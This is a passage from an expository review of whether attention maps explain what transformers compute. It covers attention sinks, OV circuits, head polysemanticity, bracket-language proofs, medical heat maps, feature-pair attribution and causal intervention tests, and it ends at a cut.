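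BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, which the weights did not reflect. For ordinary words, though, weight and length were almost uncorrelated (−0.06), and lengths within a head typically varied by only about 22% around their average. So the raw weights are most misleading for special markers and punctuation.

Length still ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include direction by measuring how much of the output o each token j supplies:

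cⱼ = αⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, vⱼ)

The cosine is 1 if the token's vector vⱼ points the same way as the output, 0 if it is perpendicular, and negative if it opposes the output. The contributions sum to 1. In the example above, A's contribution is 0.03 and B's is 0.97.

Cunningham and Cirone compared such measures on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They blanked out the value vectors of the tokens that each measure ranked highest and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. They also removed the lowest-ranked tokens, which should do little harm. Raw attention weights were the worst at identifying important tokens. Multiplying the weights by length helped, and taking direction into account as well gave the best results for every model.

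### Attention sinks

An attention sink is an extreme case of a token that receives a lot of attention but passes on little information. In large language models, it is usually the first token of the text. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the highest weight in 98% of the attention heads of widely used models such as LLaMA.

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) gives the same reason for sinks that Clark and colleagues gave for BERT's marker, which is that a head with nothing to do must still put its attention somewhere. Training makes the first token suited to this role. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), which credits Xiao and colleagues with discovering the effect in 2023, reports that the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so the key gets a high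 score even though it is short. The token's value vector is also short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) puts its length at a third to a tenth of the typical length in LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma models.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses a simple inequality to show what follows. The output of a head cannot be longer than the weighted sum of the lengths of the values:

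‖o‖ ≤ Σ αⱼ‖vⱼ‖

Suppose ordinary values have length 1, the sink's value has length 0.1, and the head gives the sink a weight of 0.9. The head's output then has a length of at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, so the head contributes very little.

A sink can affect the output without supplying information about the word at its position, because any weight it receives reduces the weight on other tokens. Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks also actively suppress information, since their value vectors point against those of the other tokens.

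Vision-language models also have sinks inside the image, where a reader could easily mistake them for regions of interest. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured these sinks at the layer where they were strongest in each model. In models whose layers attend to the whole input, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image, but the vector they contributed was only 3% to 16% as long as the output vector. Removing that contribution hardly changed the output vector's direction.

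Gemma 4 was an exception. Some of its layers attend only to a limited window and cannot reach the sink in the text. The image sinks in those layers had values of ordinary size and supplied most of the output. Someone reading an attention map therefore can't tell whether a bright patch of background matters without also measuring the values.

### Evidence from transformers in 2026

Several studies in 2026 compared attention with causal effects in transformers. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained a small transformer on a number theory problem: deciding whether an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation in two variables, has rank 0 or rank 1. Rank 0 means the equation has finitely many solutions in fractions, and rank 1 means it has infinitely many. The input was a list of 128 numbers computed from the curve, in which the numbers at prime positions determine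 all the others. The model was right about 99% of the time.

Konda then used activation patching, copying values from a rank 0 curve into the run on a rank 1 curve, one position at a time. An effect of 1 would mean the patch shifted the output all the way to that of the rank 0 curve. The table gives averages over 200 pairs of curves, with attention weights from one head in the first layer.

| Position | Effect of patching | Attention weight |
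|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | under 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | under 0.01 |
| 11 | under 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 had the largest effect but received almost no attention, while position 11 received the most attention but had little effect. One could still correctly infer from the attention map that primes matter, but not which ones. Across 50 separately trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads attended more to primes than to other positions, and seven of the ten positions with the largest effects were primes.

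This model has two layers and about 500,000 parameters, and it does one specialised task. Every single-position effect was small, so the order of positions 31 and 13 means little, though the effects of positions 31 and 11 differ more than threefold. Another head may also have attended more to position 31 than the head in the table did.

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, studied routing weights, which distribute attention over a model's depth rather than over words. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total. Javadov's model instead used a softmax to decide how much to draw from the original word vectors, earlier blocks of layers and the current state. These weights can be interpreted in the same way as attention over words. Javadov blocked one source at a time, rescaled the remaining weights, and measured the drop in the log-probability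 of the correct answer.

In the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each position separately, the current state received 60% of the weight and the original word vectors 23%. But blocking the word vectors lowered the log-probability by 6.38, compared with 1.25 for the current state. The most recently completed block received about 9% of the weight across the whole network, yet blocking it had no detectable effect, possibly because other sources compensated.

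Javadov also loaded an ordinary model into the same software. The software displayed routing weights for it too, with 84% on the current state, but a fixed formula had set them regardless of the input. A model can therefore have weights to display without having learned anything through them. Javadov tested both 0.6-billion-parameter models on 200 artificial lookup questions with four options each, and the model with learned routing got 54% right.

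Attention can also stay nearly the same while behaviour changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases in which a model obeyed or broke an instruction not to use a certain word. When the model was most inclined to use the word, "Do not" received an average attention weight of 0.006 whether the model obeyed or not, and the forbidden word received 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it didn't. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of inserted text and found that the kind that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour, while the only kind that had an effect received less. That comparison used only 36 matched cases and the attention in one layer.

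Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention directly in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They suspected that function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, help models retain earlier context, so they added a constant to the attention scores of those tokens before the softmax. At the highest setting, this raised the attention to those tokens by 16% to 24%.

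If these tokens helped because of the attention they receive, the models should have used context better. GPT-2 and a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters showed no significant improvement. A LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters got worse, though that result comes from only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got slightly worse at long ones, for a net effect of about zero. Dangal and Shakya concluded that function words help through the information in their hidden states, not through the amount of attention they receive.

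Their experiment has three weaknesses. They confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions away, so at longer distances a sink may have absorbed the added attention. They also pushed every head in every layer by the same amount, in networks that hadn't been trained with such a push, which is the kind of change Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to in 2019. All four models had fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, so the results don't establish how often attention and causal effect diverge in today's largest models.

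## The case that a correct map still leaves the mechanism open

Many findings against attention weights concern maps that mislead about what mattered, for example by giving a high weight to a token that contributed little. Rudin argues that even without such errors, when the network's prediction is right and the explanation approximates the network correctly, the explanation can leave out too much to make sense.

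In her example, the attention maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, so they can't explain why the network would call the picture a dog rather than a musical instrument. She expects this to happen often, because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and a photograph has the same edges whatever the label. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which looks like a good reason for that label when readers can't see that a wrong label can produce a similar map.

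The maps may be similar because the network uses the same region differently for the two labels, as Rudin argues, or because the method that drew them barely responds to the label, in which case neither map is accurate. One photograph isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

An example with a single label avoids this difficulty. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, describe an image classifier that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heat map showed which regions influenced the answer but did not explain the mistake. Their own method, CRAFT, cuts photographs from one class into crops and records the network's internal values for each crop in a table A. It then approximates A as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

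A ≈ UWᵀ

W contains a small number of recurring patterns, called concepts, and U records how much of each concept every crop contains. Researchers interpret a concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. CRAFT also estimates how strongly each concept affects the output and draws a heat map for each one.

For the astronaut, the two most influential concepts appeared to be dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear to shovel snow. The network had probably never seen an astronaut's trousers in training. But "dirt" and "ski pants" are names people gave to groups of image crops, and Fel and colleagues warn that concepts that make sense to people aren't necessarily the ones a model uses.

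*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) likewise argues that attribution maps in general leave people to guess which features the model detected, and that the guess may not match what the model uses.

### The medical version of the argument

In medicine, a wrong guess about what a model is doing could affect a patient's treatment. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, report that Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) found explanations useful for understanding a model's general behaviour but not for judging a single case, because users often can't tell whether the explanation is sensible and rely on an unjustified intuition.

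Cinà and colleagues defend explainable AI against this and six other criticisms, but they accept much of this one when it is applied to images. Pixels have meaning only in patterns. If a map highlights an area where a doctor sees a kidney, the doctor doesn't know whether the network also recognised a kidney or responded to something irrelevant in the same place. A highlighted patch on a chest X-ray has a brightness, a texture, an outline and a position, and the map doesn't show which of these mattered. *GANterfactual*, a paper on explaining medical images to non-experts, describes location as especially inadequate when the relevant difference is one of texture.

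The problem also affects electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. A heat map may highlight the part of the heartbeat that a cardiologist would examine, but *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* cautions that this doesn't prove the algorithm's reasoning agrees with what is known about heart disease.

Maps that look right may be riskier than maps that look wrong. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, heat maps often highlight surgical staples, pen marks and traces of a particular scanner. A doctor who sees a highlighted staple has a reason to distrust the model. If the map highlights the tumour instead, the doctor may assume the model assessed it as a doctor would, although the map contains no evidence of that.

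### Where a head attends and what it writes

In a transformer, we can state the difference between "where" and "what" exactly, because different parameters of an attention head control each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, combine a head's four parameter matrices into two:

W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_OV = W_O W_V

The first matrix, the QK circuit, determines the attention weights. The second, the OV circuit, determines what the head writes into the model's running total. If xⱼ is the vector at position j, and Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j, the head's output at position i is

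Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

An attention map shows A and leaves out W_OV.

Suppose a model has to choose between the names "Mary" and "John", whose vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first entry of a head's output is added to the score for "Mary" and the second to the score for "John". Suppose also that three heads each give "Mary" an attention weight of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, but have different OV circuits.

| What the OV circuit does to a vector | Change in score for "Mary" | Change in score for "John" |
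|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| Doubles it and reverses its sign | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| Doubles it and swaps its entries | +0.2 | +1.8 |

All three heads have the same attention map, but the first raises the score of the word it attends to, the second lowers that score, and the third mainly raises the score of the other word.

More accurate measures of contribution don't distinguish these heads either. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, the length of the weighted vector, is 1.8 for "Mary" in all three. Cunningham and Cirone's formula, which takes direction into account, attributes about 99% of each head's output to "Mary", because the OV circuit changes the token's vector and the total output in the same way. Both measures correct errors about where the output came from, but they don't describe what the head did to the information.

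Wang and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They gave it unfinished sentences in which one of two people hands something to the other. In one, Mary and John go to a store, then John gives someone a drink, so the next word should be "Mary". In 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name.

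To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from a similar sentence with three unrelated names. The replacement sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct name when applied to any of three heads, and sharply increased it for two others, which means those two had been lowering that preference.

The three helpful heads, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. To find out what these heads wrote, the researchers took the vectors of 1,000 names and passed each one through each head's OV circuit, as if the head attended only to that name. In more than 95% of cases, the name was among the five words whose scores the result raised most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

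The two harmful heads, the negative name movers, share the name movers' properties, except that they write in the opposite direction. When the researchers reversed the sign of the OV circuit, the name was among the top five in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head. Both kinds of head attend to names, though not necessarily with equal weights, and someone with only their attention maps would have no reason to think that one kind lowers the score of the name it attends to. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads make the model less confident and so reduce the penalty for mistakes in training.

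A name mover's map also does not show why the head attends to "Mary" rather than "John". Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use this information to change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John".

Attention weights become more informative once a researcher knows the OV circuit. Across 500 samples, a name mover head tended to write more strongly in a name's direction when it attended more to that name, with a correlation above 0.81.

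### Heads with several behaviours

A head can also do different things with different texts, so an explanation that holds for one task may fail elsewhere. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied this using Claude Haiku 3.5, an older language model from Anthropic, the AI company where they work. The HeadVis tool lets researchers examine a head's attention across a wide range of text, instead of only on sentences written to test one ability.

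One early-layer head had a known role in measuring the width of a line of text, by counting the characters since the last line break. Luger and colleagues found that it had three unrelated behaviours:

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Connecting the parts of a year | The model splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1" |
| Connecting the parts of a long word | The model splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from "ability" to "interpret" |
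| Measuring line width | The head attends from one line break to an earlier one |

Luger and colleagues checked whether these were a single behaviour that only looked like three to a person. They examined the head's queries, keys and outputs using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The three behaviours formed separate groups in each. The researchers say they are fairly confident in the result, but they treat this kind of analysis as a source of hypotheses rather than a test. A more direct test would be to build three heads with one behaviour each and check whether together they reproduce the original.

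Even a correctly identified behaviour can have limits that the maps don't show. When the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. They had found no sign of this cut-off in the attention patterns.

Another head did more than its known role suggested. Earlier work had found that it selected the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained such questions. It also helped with judging sentiment and dialogue between two speakers. In the examples the researchers examined, its OV circuit always copied content from the token it attended to, while its QK circuit seemed to direct attention to whatever the model was about to mention. Their best guess is that this is one general behaviour, but they don't have a description precise enough to test.

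### A country and the city that doesn't belong

The head that was hardest to interpret mostly attended between places, people and teams. Luger and colleagues found cases where it attended to the item that didn't belong, although a reader would naturally assume that it connected related things. From "Madrid", it attended to the footballer Messi rather than Modrić, though only Modrić had played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list.

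To test the pattern, the researchers generated 185 sentences stating that five cities were all in a certain country, when one was elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to each of the other four. If attention didn't depend on which cities were in the country, we would expect about 20%.

The head's parameters helped explain the result. A country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities, with an average cosine of −0.47, and was nearly perpendicular to the keys of other cities, at 0.01. The head's query and key matrices had reversed the original relationship, since the vectors for a country and its own cities pointed slightly in the same direction, at 0.17, before the head transformed them.

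The pattern was less clear in ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples weren't about places, and others involved several places in the same region with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of what the head does with places.

In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87, which seemed to make no sense. Using a method that divides an attention score among pairs of features (internal patterns that represent recognisable concepts), the researchers found that a feature for Zambia was active at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", a Zambian nonprofit, and had written the Zambia feature there. The later head was therefore responding to a mismatch between Ivory Coast and Zambia, and the word "a" itself mattered little.

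The researchers tested this explanation by replacing "Ivory Coast" with other places:

| Place in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

The fall from 0.87 to 0.08 overstates how much of the attention was due to the mismatch. Other African countries don't match Zambia either, yet their median was only 0.27, so something else about Ivory Coast must have increased the attention. Comparing 0.27 with 0.08 is fairer and still supports the explanation, though for only one text. These experiments also concern why the head attends where it does, so they don't establish what it then writes.

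The example shows a problem with using attention to rule out an explanation. The attention map correctly shows that the head took information from the position of "a". But a reader who assumed that this position held information only about the word "a" would wrongly conclude that Zambia had no influence.

### Bracket languages

Bracket matching is a simpler setting in which researchers can prove what attention patterns leave undetermined. In a Dyck language, every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket in the right order, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To choose the correct closing bracket, a program must identify the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. An easily interpretable transformer would attend to that bracket. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, call this pattern stack-like, after the data structure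 that programs use for the task.

They proved that a two-layer transformer can instead solve the task with uniform attention, where every available position gets the same weight. In their construction, the first layer identifies each bracket's type and how deeply it is nested. The second layer gives a matched pair of brackets opposite values, so they cancel. Suppose the text so far is "[()", and the values are as follows:

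| Token | Value |
|---|---|
| Start marker | 0 |
| [ | +b₁ |
| ( | +b₂ |
| ) | −b₂ |

With equal weights, the average is b₁/4. Only the term for the unmatched square bracket remains, and later steps in the model can use it to determine that the next closing bracket must be "]". The attention map would be the same shade everywhere, even though the model had computed which bracket was unmatched.

Training also produced many different attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers that all reached at least 97% accuracy on text like their training data, but most did not learn stack-like attention. Across models trained from 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between attention patterns on one sequence was 2.20 with information about word position and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. The difference fell to 0.24 when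 the researchers restricted the first layer to each bracket's type and depth, so a model's design can greatly reduce the number of patterns it is likely to learn.

They also asked whether a pattern that does look interpretable can mislead. Their proposition on this point applies to a transformer with any number of layers. Whatever query and key matrices the layers have, there is a final layer for which

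T(Z) = 0 for every input Z

Attention patterns can't determine what a transformer computes, even if a researcher has the patterns from every layer. Setting the final layer's weights and bias to zero proves this. The attention heads can still produce any pattern that their queries and keys allow, including a perfectly stack-like one, but the transformer's output no longer depends on those patterns.

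The proof shows only what is possible, and a model that always outputs zero has no practical use, so Wen and colleagues also trained transformers to copy a sequence of brackets exactly. A one-layer model was more than 90% accurate and seemed to attend only to closing brackets. A four-layer model was more than 96% accurate, and several of its layers had easily described attention patterns, such as attending to closing brackets. Copying doesn't require analysing the bracket structure, although these patterns might suggest that the models were doing so. A transformer adds each attention layer's output to the vector already at that position, so the original token can reach the output without attention.

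In another four-layer model, some of the attention went to closing brackets and some to the current token. Attending to the current token is a sensible way to copy it. So an interpretable pattern can be misleading or correct, and we can't tell which from the map alone. These examples are few and come from small models, and a pattern that doesn't fit the task may still affect the output.

The same problem applies to other individual parts of a model. Wen and colleagues proved that two transformers can share any one weight matrix and still compute different functions. Reading a head's OV circuit, for example, shows what the head writes but not how later layers use it. Wen and colleagues accept that researchers can still work out a particular model's mechanism by studying how its parts work together.

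### What an accurate map can rule out

These examples don't make accurate maps useless. As the optimistic view holds, they can still narrow the possibilities. For two possible mechanisms, M₁ and M₂, probability theory gives

P(M₁ | map) / P(M₂ | map) = [P(map | M₁) / P(map | M₂)] × [P(M₁) / P(M₂)]

The last fraction is how much more likely M₁ seemed than M₂ before anyone saw the map. If both mechanisms would produce the same map, the fraction before it equals 1 and the map doesn't change those odds. This is the case when a doctor wants to know whether a network used a kidney's shape or its texture. But if the question is whether a classifier used a wolf's fur or the snow behind it, the two mechanisms would produce very different maps, so an accurate map nearly settles which one the classifier used.

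A map can be evidence against a proposed mechanism. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* compared networks trained on whole chest X-rays with networks trained on images of the lungs alone. The networks trained on whole X-rays had better F1 scores, but in two of them, the heat maps for "lung opacity" (an abnormally light area in the lung) and for "normal" almost entirely missed the lungs. The study concluded that these networks had not necessarily learned to recognise opacity and were unreliable for real use. If the maps were accurate, that conclusion is sound, but it doesn't tell us what the networks used instead.

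The maps for the other networks mostly highlighted the lungs. This is much weaker evidence that those networks recognised disease, because their images contained little else to highlight.

An attention map like the one in the Zambia example can't rule out a mechanism in this way, because it doesn't trace the output back to the input itself.

Location can also reveal more when each part of the input has a clear meaning. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a model that uses electronic health records. If an explanation highlights a patient's body mass index and glucose level, a doctor may have enough information to judge whether the prediction is sensible, whereas a highlighted area of an X-ray still needs interpretation. Even with health records, an importance score alone doesn't show whether high glucose raised or lowered the predicted risk, or whether it mattered only in combination with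 body mass index.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested when heat maps help people understand a model. They recruited 1,150 people online and showed them images with a classifier's predictions. Some also saw heat maps. Everyone then tried to predict the classifier's output for new images, without any maps. The researchers scored the maps by dividing the accuracy of people who had seen them by that of people who hadn't, and combining the results from three sessions. A score above 1 means the maps helped.

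The participants worked on three tasks. In the first, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. The second was classifying leaves, which is hard for non-experts. The third used photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, and the classifier had misclassified half of them. The control map highlighted visually striking areas and did not depend on the classifier.

| Type of map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
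|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

With the huskies and wolves, knowing where the classifier looked was almost the same as knowing its rule. Grad-CAM, which locates influential regions using a network's later layers, helped people a lot in predicting the classifier's output. The maps helped somewhat with the leaves. None of the maps helped with the ImageNet photographs, where a map can highlight the right object without explaining the wrong label, as happened with the astronaut.

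More faithful maps might not have solved this problem. Colin and colleagues found that none of the standard measures of faithfulness predicted when a map would help people. Measures of how complex a map was, or how hard it was to identify the features behind the decision, predicted failures better. Fel and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on CRAFT, which shows people examples of what the network detected as well as where it detected it. CRAFT significantly improved the results in two of three scenarios.

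## The case for testing each look by intervention

An attention map highlights information but doesn't show what the model does with it. On the interventionist view, any guess about that is a hypothesis that experiments can test. Kadem and Zheng (2026) take this view in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of research on attention heads. They value attention maps as a source of hypotheses, but argue that only causal tests establish which patterns drive a model's behaviour.

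*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's refusal of harmful requests to illustrate which claims different experiments support. If the internal values at one layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher can conclude that the layer contains information about refusal, but not that it computes refusal. If changing those values makes the model refuse more often, the researcher can conclude that the change has this effect on the prompts tested, but not that these values are the refusal mechanism.

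Joshi and colleagues also compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. Readers could interpret about half as stronger than the evidence supported. The comparison relied on common verbs such as "encodes", so it shows that the wording is often loose, not that the results are wrong.

### Four claims and a further requirement

Evidence that a model looked at some place can lead to four claims, each stronger than the one before.

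| Claim | Test that supports it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model drew on this place | Block what the model gathers from the place, and the output changes | The output stays the same, even when other parts of the model can't compensate |
| The answer depends on what is there | Replace the content with something comparable, and the answer changes to match | The answer stays the same whatever the place contains |
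| The dependence runs through this path | Change only the values that travel through certain heads, and the answer changes | The answer stays the same when only those values change |
| The model performs this operation along the path | Change a quantity that the operation uses, and the answer changes as predicted | The answer differs from the prediction |

Blocking attention to a word is a weaker test than replacing the content there. Blocking attention to a sink can change the output even if the word there has no bearing on the answer, whereas replacing the content shows whether the answer changes with it. Lapuschkin and colleagues' edits to the copyright notice showed that the classifier's answer depended on it, but not which parts of the classifier responded to it or what those parts computed. Wang and colleagues went further with GPT-2 small by identifying a path through individual heads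 and testing what those heads wrote.

All four claims also have to hold beyond the prompts studied. An experiment on one sentence shows what happened in that sentence, and the model may process a paraphrase differently.

### Why the model says "Sally"

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continued with "Sally".

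The researchers, who work at Anthropic, had previously studied this prompt with an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model's features influence one another and the output. The graph strongly connected the "Sally" features at the first "Sally" to the output "Sally". In other words, the model produced "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues write that this "is not a useful explanation of the model's computation". Because the graph treated the attention weights as fixed, it could not show why the heads attended to that word rather than another.

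They first worked out which heads carried the information. For a connection between a source feature s at one position and a target feature t at another, the contribution of one head is

aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ W_OV vₛ) × attention weight

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activity levels of the source and target features, and vₛ and vₜ are their vectors. The formula accounts for both where a head attends and what it writes, so a head contributes a lot if it attends strongly to the source's position and its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature.

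### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

To find out why these heads attended to "Sally", Kamath and colleagues split up their attention scores. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to approximate a model's internal vector as a sum of a small number of features. A score is the product of a query and a key, and both come from such vectors. Multiplying the two sums gives one term for every pair of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the formula:

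score = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √dₖ + bias terms

zᵢ is the activity of feature i at the position gathering information, and qᵢ is what that feature adds to the query. zⱼ and kⱼ are the equivalents for the position that receives attention. In practice there are also terms for whatever the autoencoders fail to reproduce.

Several pairs can contribute at once. In another prompt, the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", and the model adds "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that features for "Mary" at the end of the text interacted with features for "the token after Mary" at "Sue". Features for the name of an aunt or uncle also interacted with each other, while mixed pairs contributed little. The numbers in this illustration are invented:

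| Feature at the final "Mary" | Feature at "Sue" | Activities | Strength of pair | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Token after "Mary" | 2 × 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| "Mary" | Name of an aunt or uncle | 2 × 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | Token after "Mary" | 1 × 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | Name of an aunt or uncle | 1 × 2 | 1 | 2.0 |

The score is 5.4. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sue" would lower it to 3.0, so the split predicts the result of an intervention.

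The table explains only the score for "Sue", but the attention weight also depends on the scores of competing positions. If the only other position scored 4.4, "Sue" would get a weight of 0.73. If it scored 7.4, "Sue" would get 0.12, and the table would be the same. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the pairs for every position, including pairs that lower a score, but they still have to search by hand for the competitors that matter.

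Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split attention scores in a different way. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, they used a statistical method to divide the space of queries and keys into interpretable parts, and could then attribute scores to those parts.

### What happened when the researchers changed the features

The feature pairs suggested that the model completes "Aunt" in two steps. Early in the text, some heads carry information from "Aunt" to "Sally", marking "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Their queries respond to first names and their keys to titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." At the end of the text, other heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles, and copy them.

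Kamath and colleagues tested the second step by steering, which means increasing or decreasing a feature's activity while the model runs. They selected the heads that contributed most, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They then reduced the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", but only in the calculation of those heads' attention scores, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts. It could therefore still predict that an aunt's name came next.

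This result supports the claims that the model used "Sally" and that the information passed through these heads. If the model had still output "Sally", the proposed path would have been wrong or incomplete. The "Mary Sue" prompt suggests that the answer depends on which name is there, although replacing only "Sally" would be a cleaner test.

The evidence that the model searches for an aunt's name and copies it is weaker. Removing a feature that raises an attention score will reduce attention whatever the feature represents. A more demanding test would add the feature to a different name and check whether the model outputs that name instead.

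### Moving the mark of a correct answer

The researchers ran a test of that kind on a multiple-choice question. They asked the model when World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answered "B", and the attribution graph again showed only that the model had attended to the letter B.

The feature pairs suggested that the heads generally attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and did so more strongly when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. Luger and colleagues describe the matching query feature as "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question".

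Kamath and colleagues reduced the "correct answer" feature on option B. In two further experiments, they did the same while adding the feature to option A or option C. The answer should then move to A or C if the heads select whichever option has the feature, but not if they respond directly to the year 1945 or to the option's place in the list. The researchers report that the experiments validated their proposed mechanism.

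This is better evidence for an operation than the "Sally" experiment, because the proposed mechanism predicted a specific new answer. But the mechanism explains only how the model selects an option that already has the feature. The researchers couldn't fully trace how the model had determined that 1945 was correct. The graph pointed to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but the parts of the vectors that the autoencoders failed to reproduce hid the rest.

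Such tests can also distinguish between operations that use the same words. For example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they didn't. They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of a banana and compares it with the stated colour.

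In the "yellow" question, the researchers increased a "red" feature and reduced a "yellow" one in the queries of both groups of heads. Attention to "banana" fell in the heads that respond to a match and rose in those that respond to a mismatch, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". An attention map averaged over all heads could look much the same for both questions.

### When other heads compensate

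The "Sally" experiment required steering many heads at once. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts doing so. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they could produce the same effect by steering fewer than half as many.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, had found a similar response in a model with 7 billion parameters. They measured a layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the predicted word. The total effect is the change in that score when a researcher replaces the layer's output and lets all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the replacement should also disrupt later layers.

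McGrath and colleagues ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 prompts about facts. When they ablated a middle layer, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost score. Some later attention layers contributed more than before. Other parts, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation for individual heads too, in several families of models and on ordinary text. They calculated it as

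self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word. Ablating the head removes that contribution, but the score falls by only 0.2, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Some self-repair happens without a backup head. Before the final output, the model rescales its internal vector by a factor that depends on the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the rescaling makes the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes the model predicted the correct word better without the head.

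Compensation makes a negative result hard to interpret. If ablating a head leaves the answer unchanged, the head may have had no role, or other parts may have taken over its role. The many heads that Michel and colleagues removed without much loss could include both kinds. Freezing the rest of the model, as Kamath and colleagues did with attention, helps to distinguish them. But any claim that a head was necessary must then specify what the researcher held fixed, as Joshi and colleagues also point out.

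### Right answers through the wrong path

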